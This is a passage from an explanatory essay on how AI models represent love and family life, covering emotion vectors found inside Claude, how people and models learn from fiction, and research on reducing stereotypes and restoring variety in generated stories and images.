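After removing variation that also occurred in neutral text, the researchers had one pattern, or vector, for each emotion. The "loving" vector made words such as "treasure" and "loved" more likely and words such as "supposedly" and "allegedly" less likely.

These vectors come from stories the model wrote itself, so they might reflect love as it appears in generated fiction. The researchers partly addressed this by testing the vectors on a large collection of other documents, where each was most active in passages expressing its emotion. The vectors also differed from each other in ways that matched human ratings of emotions. The largest difference, from unpleasant to pleasant, correlated with those ratings at .81, and the second, from calm to intense, at .66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising,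 because much simpler analyses of emotion words might show the same pattern.

In a more informative test, a user writes that things have been either really good or really hard in a ten-year marriage, then describes plans for an anniversary party in the same words. If the model only associated anniversaries with happiness, the difference in its activity between the two versions should disappear during the description of the party. The difference persisted in the later stages of the model's processing, and the "happy" vector was much more active in the good version just before the answer began. The model therefore seems to combine the party with the state of the marriage, as a person who understood marriage would, which is some evidence that it can recognise feelings in a new case.

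The "loving" vector is harder to interpret. In one set of 12 scenarios, it was active before the model's answer every time, including in scenarios about an eviction, a break-in and a happy 30-year marriage. In another set, it rose between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer, even when the user complained about a boring report. Sofroniew and colleagues think it prepares a caring reply. If so, the vector may represent an assistant's general warmth at least as much as the love of a husband or a sister. Comparing it with the features that people consider central to love, such as trust, could help to distinguish the two.

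Emotion vectors also affect what the model does. The researchers asked Claude to choose between activities, then added the "blissful" vector to its internal numbers while it read about some of them. The preference scores of those activities rose by an average of 212 Elo points, enough to raise an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the scores by 303 points.

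Sofroniew and colleagues call this "functional emotion" and say it doesn't imply felt experience. They also found no steady internal activity that represented an emotional state throughout a conversation. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even the functional claim has only partial support. In people, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas Claude's patterns change its output without reorganising these processes.

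Another objection in the same critique is that human emotions have variable patterns in the brain, while those in Claude are uniform. This is less persuasive, because averaging 1,200 stories produces a single pattern for each emotion however much the individual cases vary. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment by neuroscientists at Stanford, calls it debatable whether we can learn about emotional computations in brains from those in a model.

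### People who learn about love from books

People also learn about lives they haven't lived. Children know a good deal about marriage, and the never-married students in Segrin and Nabi's study could describe a marriage in detail. If second-hand learning ruled out understanding, much of what people know would not count as understanding.

Research on blind people suggests that a learned picture of love doesn't amount to understanding it. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colours much as sighted people do. They presumably learned this from what others say, although they also have touch and other senses that a language model lacks. But they still don't know what red looks like. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Many philosophers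 think she learns something when she first sees red, and others think she only gains an ability, such as imagining it. On either view, a reader who has never been in love could know a great deal about love and still lack something.

Readers also pick up false facts from stories. In experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues, people read short stories containing factual errors and later repeated some of them in a general-knowledge test. Warning them that fiction may contain errors didn't help. Having them press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Warnings in models' training documents have a similarly weak effect, and it would be inconsistent to treat this as proof that a model understands nothing without concluding the same about people.

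People's memories also drift towards the typical. In one of Fehr's studies, participants tended to falsely remember being shown central features of love, but not peripheral ones. Someone who reads about an unusual couple may therefore remember them as more typical than they were.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Love's Knowledge* that some truths about human life, including love, need the form of a novel. Critics reply that a novel gives no evidence that its picture is accurate. Both can be right if readers learn what jealousy may feel like, or which small acts can show devotion, but not how common either is. Fiction would then help people recognise love in new cases but leave them with poor estimates of how couples usually behave.

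Experience can correct those estimates. Suppose that romances lead someone to expect a couple to make up on the same day after 80% of quarrels, and that the person holds this belief as firmly as if it came from 20 observed quarrels. If *k* of the next *n* quarrels in the person's own relationship end that way, a reasonable new estimate is

(20 × 0.8 + *k*) / (20 + *n*)

After 60 quarrels, 30 of which ended the same day, the estimate falls from 80% to 57.5%. A model can make a similar adjustment within a conversation if a user describes those quarrels. But it will start the next conversation at 80% again unless the developer gives it a memory or trains it further.

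A person also has a stake in judging correctly, because someone who misjudges a partner may lose them. After giving bad advice about a quarrel, a model usually gets no feedback on what happened. Training on people's ratings provides some correction, but raters typically judge the advice before anyone has followed it.

Experience has limits too, because one marriage is a small sample and people can explain away what doesn't fit their beliefs. The heavy television viewers in Gerbner's research, for instance, met women every day but still tended to hold more sexist attitudes than light viewers.

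## What corrects the picture, and what the correction should aim at

A model can't correct its picture of families from its own experience of family life, so its developers and users have to correct it. They first have to decide what the picture should match. It could match family life as it statistically is, the variety of families that people depict, or what the user has in mind. It could also be deliberately fairer than the record. For the prompt "a family", these targets call for different pictures.

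| Target | What a hundred pictures of "a family" should show |
|---|---|
| Life as it is | Each kind of family as often as it occurs in a stated country, with some people tired or cross |
| Human depictions | As much variety as in the pictures people caption "a family", many of them posed |
| The user's wishes | Whatever each user imagined, perhaps two parents and two children nearly every time |
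| A fairer picture | More of the families that the record neglects, possibly more than their real share |

One argument for the statistical target is that outsiders can check it. Another is that people may take a picture in a schoolbook or an advertisement as typical. But someone has to choose which country's statistics to use, and household statistics cover only part of what a picture shows. Accurate shares also mean that small groups rarely appear. If 1% of families are of a certain kind, a user who asks for four pictures has about a 4% chance of seeing such a family.

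Human depictions are a more natural target for fiction, since a love story makes no claim about how often people fall in love. But a model corrected to match them would also take on their bias, which may be better than the model's in one respect and worse in another. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, had Stable Diffusion XL generate "a photo of a person" 10,000 times. By their classifier, 47% of the people were white and 65% were men. In a sample of 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, which they take to be its training data, 63% were white and half were women. Matching that sample's proportions would fix the shortage of women but increase the share of white people.

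Following the user's wishes makes sense because the user knows what the picture is for. But a model can infer little about those wishes from a two-word prompt, and the user may have formed them from the same films and photographs that shaped the model.

The argument for a fairer picture is that people from overlooked families should see themselves too, and that pictures may influence viewers. But "fair" is hard to define. Equal shares, for instance, depend on how people are divided into groups. The face dataset that AlDahoul and colleagues used has seven racial categories, including East Asian and Southeast Asian. With equal shares, these two would together make up 29% of pictures, but the researchers merged them into one category, which reduces their combined share to 17%.

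*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) asked 525 Americans how image generators should represent men and women in different occupations. The most popular choice was to match the actual shares of men and women in each occupation (44%), followed by equal shares (32%) and "it doesn't matter" (18%). Only 4% wanted pictures that go against the stereotype to reduce inequality, and 1% wanted exaggerated differences.

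Accuracy and equality, the two popular choices, often require a change in the same direction. Women are about 20% of American software developers but were 2% of those Stable Diffusion XL drew, so an accurate share would be ten times as large and an equal share 25 times as large. Women tended to prefer accurate shares after seeing only pictures of objects, but equal shares after seeing balanced or counter-stereotypic pictures of people at work, while men's preferences didn't shift. People might answer differently about families, for which accuracy is harder to define.

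### Rewriting the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest correction, because it needs no access to the model. Barve, Mao and colleagues tested it on DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025). They used 100 short prompts that named a nationality, occupation or adjective, and produced four pictures per prompt with each generator.

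GPT-4o then answered 9 to 12 yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as whether they reinforced a negative stereotype about clothing, age or skin tone. The researchers' Social Stereotype Index is the share of questions answered "yes". GPT-4o also rewrote each prompt to reduce the stereotypes, and the generators produced new pictures.

| Kind of prompt | Index before | Index after | Reduction |
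|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 61% |
| Occupation | 0.35 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Adjective | 0.37 | 0.18 | 51% |

For nationalities, which had 12 questions, this is a drop from about four stereotypes to fewer than two. The same model wrote the new prompts and judged the results, so it may have favoured pictures that followed its own instructions. Two of the researchers checked 90 sets of pictures and agreed with about 88% of its judgements, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

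The index doesn't measure whether the new pictures are accurate. GPT-4o turned "a Bangladeshi person" into a confident, smartly dressed person in a city, who was meant to reflect the country's modernity. The pictures changed from markets and villages to skylines, social events and offices. This replaces a stereotype with something close to idealisation, and Barve and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures lost some cultural detail.

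Some defaults survived the rewriting. Dietitians were still all women, furious people were still all men, and a musician was still a Black man with a guitar, though now on a stage. The rewritten prompts also tended to produce groups instead of single people. A request for a CEO, for example, produced a varied group around a conference table.

Barve and colleagues asked 17 people to describe or sketch what they expected before seeing any pictures. Participants often found the stereotypical pictures closer to their expectations, even though many said they valued diversity. One participant thought the original pictures of "a beautiful person", mostly light-skinned women, matched his idea of beauty, but he preferred the more varied set once he saw it. His change of mind suggests that a user's first expectation is a poor guide to what they would choose from a wider range, though 17 volunteers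 recruited through Reddit can't show how common such reactions are.

### Asking for a distribution

For text, a user can get more variety by changing what each request asks for. Zhang and colleagues, whose account of typicality bias blames raters for part of the sameness, call their method verbalized sampling. It works as follows:

1. Ask for several answers at once, say five love stories, and for the probability of each.
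2. To get less typical stories, ask only for those with a probability below some limit, such as 10%.
3. Pick one at random, using the stated probabilities as weights or giving each the same chance.

Zhang and colleagues reason that a model asked for one love story will most likely write a typical one, but a model asked for a distribution of love stories will most likely list several, with some of the variety it learned in pretraining. They report that, in creative writing, asking for a distribution produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary requests did, with larger gains for more capable models.

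The main drawback is that the model writes five stories for each one used. The model also generates the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would tell each story. They may still be useful, since models are usually better at stating a distribution than at sampling from it.

More variety doesn't always make a model's output more realistic. If a model gives a couple with two children a probability of 40%, allowing only answers with a probability below 10% excludes the most common kind of family. That could suit someone who wants ideas for a novel, but it would make a sample less realistic.

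Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested a similar method that doesn't ask the model to state probabilities. They asked Qwen and Llama models of several sizes for stories that begin "Once upon a time", and had another model label features such as the main character's name, the place and the genre. Asking for several different stories in one conversation increased the variety of these labels, but the post-trained models still fell well short of their base models. Stories from base models became more varied with model size, while those from post-trained models mostly became less varied. Prompting therefore recovers only part of the variety that post-training removes, and the remaining gap may be wider in larger models.

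### Keeping the variety of the corpus

Springer and colleagues try to prevent the loss during training. They treat writing as two choices, what a text is about and how to write it:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ *R*(*z* | *x*) *Q*(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the text, and *z* is a short list of tags for the text, such as its topic, place and characters. *R* is how often the model chooses each list, and *Q* is how it writes a text with those tags. The sum runs over all possible lists. Post-training is supposed to improve *Q*, but ordinary training on example answers also narrows *R* to the subjects in those examples.

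To prevent this, the researchers put tags in front of each passage during pretraining, so the model learns to predict both tags and text. The example answers in post-training also have tags, but training mostly ignores the model's errors on the tags, which leaves *R* nearly unchanged. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes tags, such as "LOCATION:Baghdad", and then a story to fit them.

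The table gives the entropy of the story labels, which is higher when stories spread more evenly over more names, places and genres. The last column is the loss under ordinary training divided by the loss with tags.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary training on examples | Training with tags | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 3.7 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 2.3 |
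| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 6.5 |

The abstract's claim of six times less collapse is true of the largest model, but the improvement was much smaller for the two smaller models. The models with tags scored about the same as those without on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. One language model wrote the tags, labelled the finished stories and judged their quality, so the experiment partly measures variety in the same features the tags describe.

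The method takes a lot of resources. Another model has to tag the pretraining corpus, and the tags take up space that would otherwise go to ordinary text. Developers can't simply add it to a finished model either, because most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers left the tags out of pretraining. The researchers also trained their models no further than example answers, so it isn't clear whether the variety would survive preference training.

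Even if this method worked perfectly, it would restore the variety of the corpus along with its reporting bias. Correcting that bias requires a target from outside the corpus.

### Training towards a stated target

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses real people's answers as the target and measures variety by how often two independent answers coincide. If answer *i* has a share *p*ᵢ among people and *q*ᵢ in the model, the collision ratio is

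*R* = (*q*₁² + *q*₂² + …) / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

This *R* is unrelated to the one for tags. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means too much. For example, 50% of the love stories end in parting, 30% in a wedding and 20% with nothing settled, so two stories chosen at random have the same ending with a probability of 0.38. For a model that sharpens the shares to 78, 17 and 5%, the probability is 0.64, so the ratio is about 1.7. For a model that gives each ending a third, the ratio is about 0.9.

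The researchers trained four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on individual answers to American and international opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. A little training made the fourth model worse, raising its ratio to as much as 2.2. After about 3,000 examples, all four had medians within 10% of 1 on every survey. This is good evidence that a lack of variety isn't built into language models, although results for particular groups on single questions could still be far off.

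Models can also produce too much variety. When the researchers asked for computer programs, both Qwen models wrote solutions that differed more from one another than people's did, while both of Google's Gemma models wrote solutions too similar to one another. Training on people's programs moved all four models towards the human level of variety. A method that always increases variety would have made the Qwen models worse.

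The paper also proves that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most √KL(*p*‖*q*), where KL is the extra penalty the model gets in next-word training compared with a perfect copy of the target. A model that has nearly learned the target must therefore have nearly the right variety. But a model can have the right variety and still be wrong about how love stories end. For example, a model that swapped the shares of parted and unsettled couples would have a ratio of exactly 1.

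Training a model to match the distribution of people's answers can also improve its match on new questions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to match the shares of Americans who gave each answer to political and social questions. Jo measured the distance between the model's distribution and the real one by how much of the distribution would have to move, and how far along the answer scale. This distance averaged 0.22 before training and 0.13 on unseen questions afterwards. Choosing the best single temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17. In a separate test, training on one topic, such as politics, improved the match on nearly every other topic.

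Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where the target is the set of answers 100 people gave to prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read." The gain on unseen questions was smaller, with average error falling from 0.74 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The training also damaged the model's creative writing. About one story in three broke off early, more stories were about a girl in a village, and jokes stopped before the punchline.

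The damage may have come more from the form of the training data than from the aim of matching people. The game's answers are a word or two long, and the model learned to stop early. Training on the opinion questions, which have only letters as answers, made no obvious difference to its stories and jokes. It did lower the model's score on a general-knowledge test, whereas training on the game raised it. Jo suggests reasons for these opposite effects but did not test them, and he studied only one very small model.

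Users can also set a target for the mix of people an image generator shows. AlDahoul and colleagues trained 12 variants of Stable Diffusion XL, one for each combination of six races and two genders, on generated portraits of people in 21 occupations. For each new picture, a program picks a variant at random, weighted by the shares the user wants. With equal shares, the system produced roughly equal numbers of men and women for every attribute and occupation tested. It also evened out the racial mix in pictures for "parent" and "sibling", which had mostly shown white people.

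It's unclear how this would work for a family, because each variant was trained on portraits of one kind of person, and a family picture usually needs several. The system also targets only race and gender, so it could show equal numbers of Black and white parents who are all young and smiling.

Equal shares don't make the members of a group look any less alike. To make them more varied, the researchers trained another version on real photographs from Flickr. The average similarity between pictures of Middle Eastern people fell from 0.61 to 0.41, on a measure where identical faces would score 1.

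For family life, the hardest part of such training would be finding the target data. Surveys record how many children people have and what they think about marriage, but much less of what they say at dinner. People answering surveys may also describe their homes as happier than they are.

### What the pictures do to viewers

If generated pictures change what people believe, the case for making them fairer than the record is stronger. AlDahoul and colleagues tested whether they do in four survey experiments with American participants. People looked at six generated pictures, answered questions about each one, and then immediately estimated a percentage. For comparison, 135 people answered each percentage question without seeing any pictures.

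| Percentage to estimate | Pictures in the non-inclusive set | Pictures in the inclusive set | Estimate after the non-inclusive set | Estimate after the inclusive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people in an occupation | All white | Six races | No clear change | Lower |
| Men in an occupation | All men | Half men | Higher | Lower |
| Middle Eastern men with beards | All bearded | Varied facial hair | Higher | Lower |
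| Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | All covered | Half covered | Higher | Lower |

Whether the researchers said the pictures came from AI or from an artist made no significant difference. They describe the higher estimates as more biased and the lower ones as less biased, but they compared them with the estimates of people who had seen no pictures, not with the true percentages, so some of the lower estimates could be less accurate. People had also just noted the race, gender, beard or head covering in each picture, which may have led them to treat the six pictures as a sample. The effect lasted at least a few moments, but it may not last longer.

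In three studies by Sim and colleagues, 1,881 participants used what they thought was a new image generator, then took a timed word-sorting test of how strongly they associated brilliance with men.

| Pictures people saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Stereotypical, all four pictures | 0.18 | | |
| Stereotypical, at least three of four | 0.15 | | |
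| Half women, half men | 0.22 | | 0.17 |
| Counter-stereotypic, all four pictures | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical pictures did not strengthen the association. Counter-stereotypic pictures weakened it in the first study, but the difference from the objects-only group could easily be chance in the second and disappeared in the third. A simple average of the three differences is about 0.04, roughly a tenth of the usual spread between people. In the first study, the researchers also asked people directly about brilliance, and the pictures did not change their answers.

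Sim and colleagues had some participants from the first study take the test again about ten weeks later. But the immediate effect didn't replicate, so it is a weak basis for studying a lasting one. They also found that more frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist beliefs, which could mean that the pictures influence users or that people with such beliefs use generators more.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Someone who sees six male accountants can raise their estimate of how many accountants are men without associating men more strongly with brilliance. The television studies found only small correlations even among viewers with years of exposure, so neither a null result nor a shifted estimate after a few minutes can settle whether there is a slow effect. Neither AlDahoul's nor Sim's team showed people pictures of families, so any effect on beliefs about family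 life is a guess.

Generated pictures may have a more direct effect on what people publish. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva, and ran five experiments with 2,994 American adults. The more stereotypical images a set contained, the more likely people were to choose one. Chance explains part of this, since someone who picks at random from four pictures will choose a stereotypical one 75% of the time if three are stereotypical. People's existing biases also played a part. These choices were immediate, so they can't show whether the pictures had a lasting effect on anyone's beliefs.

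Telling people about the stereotypes led them to correct their choices only when the stereotype seemed harmful. Most people would probably see nothing harmful in a picture of a smiling couple with two children on a lawn. If so, warning users about such pictures would do little, and a generator that offered pictures of other families alongside them would have more effect.
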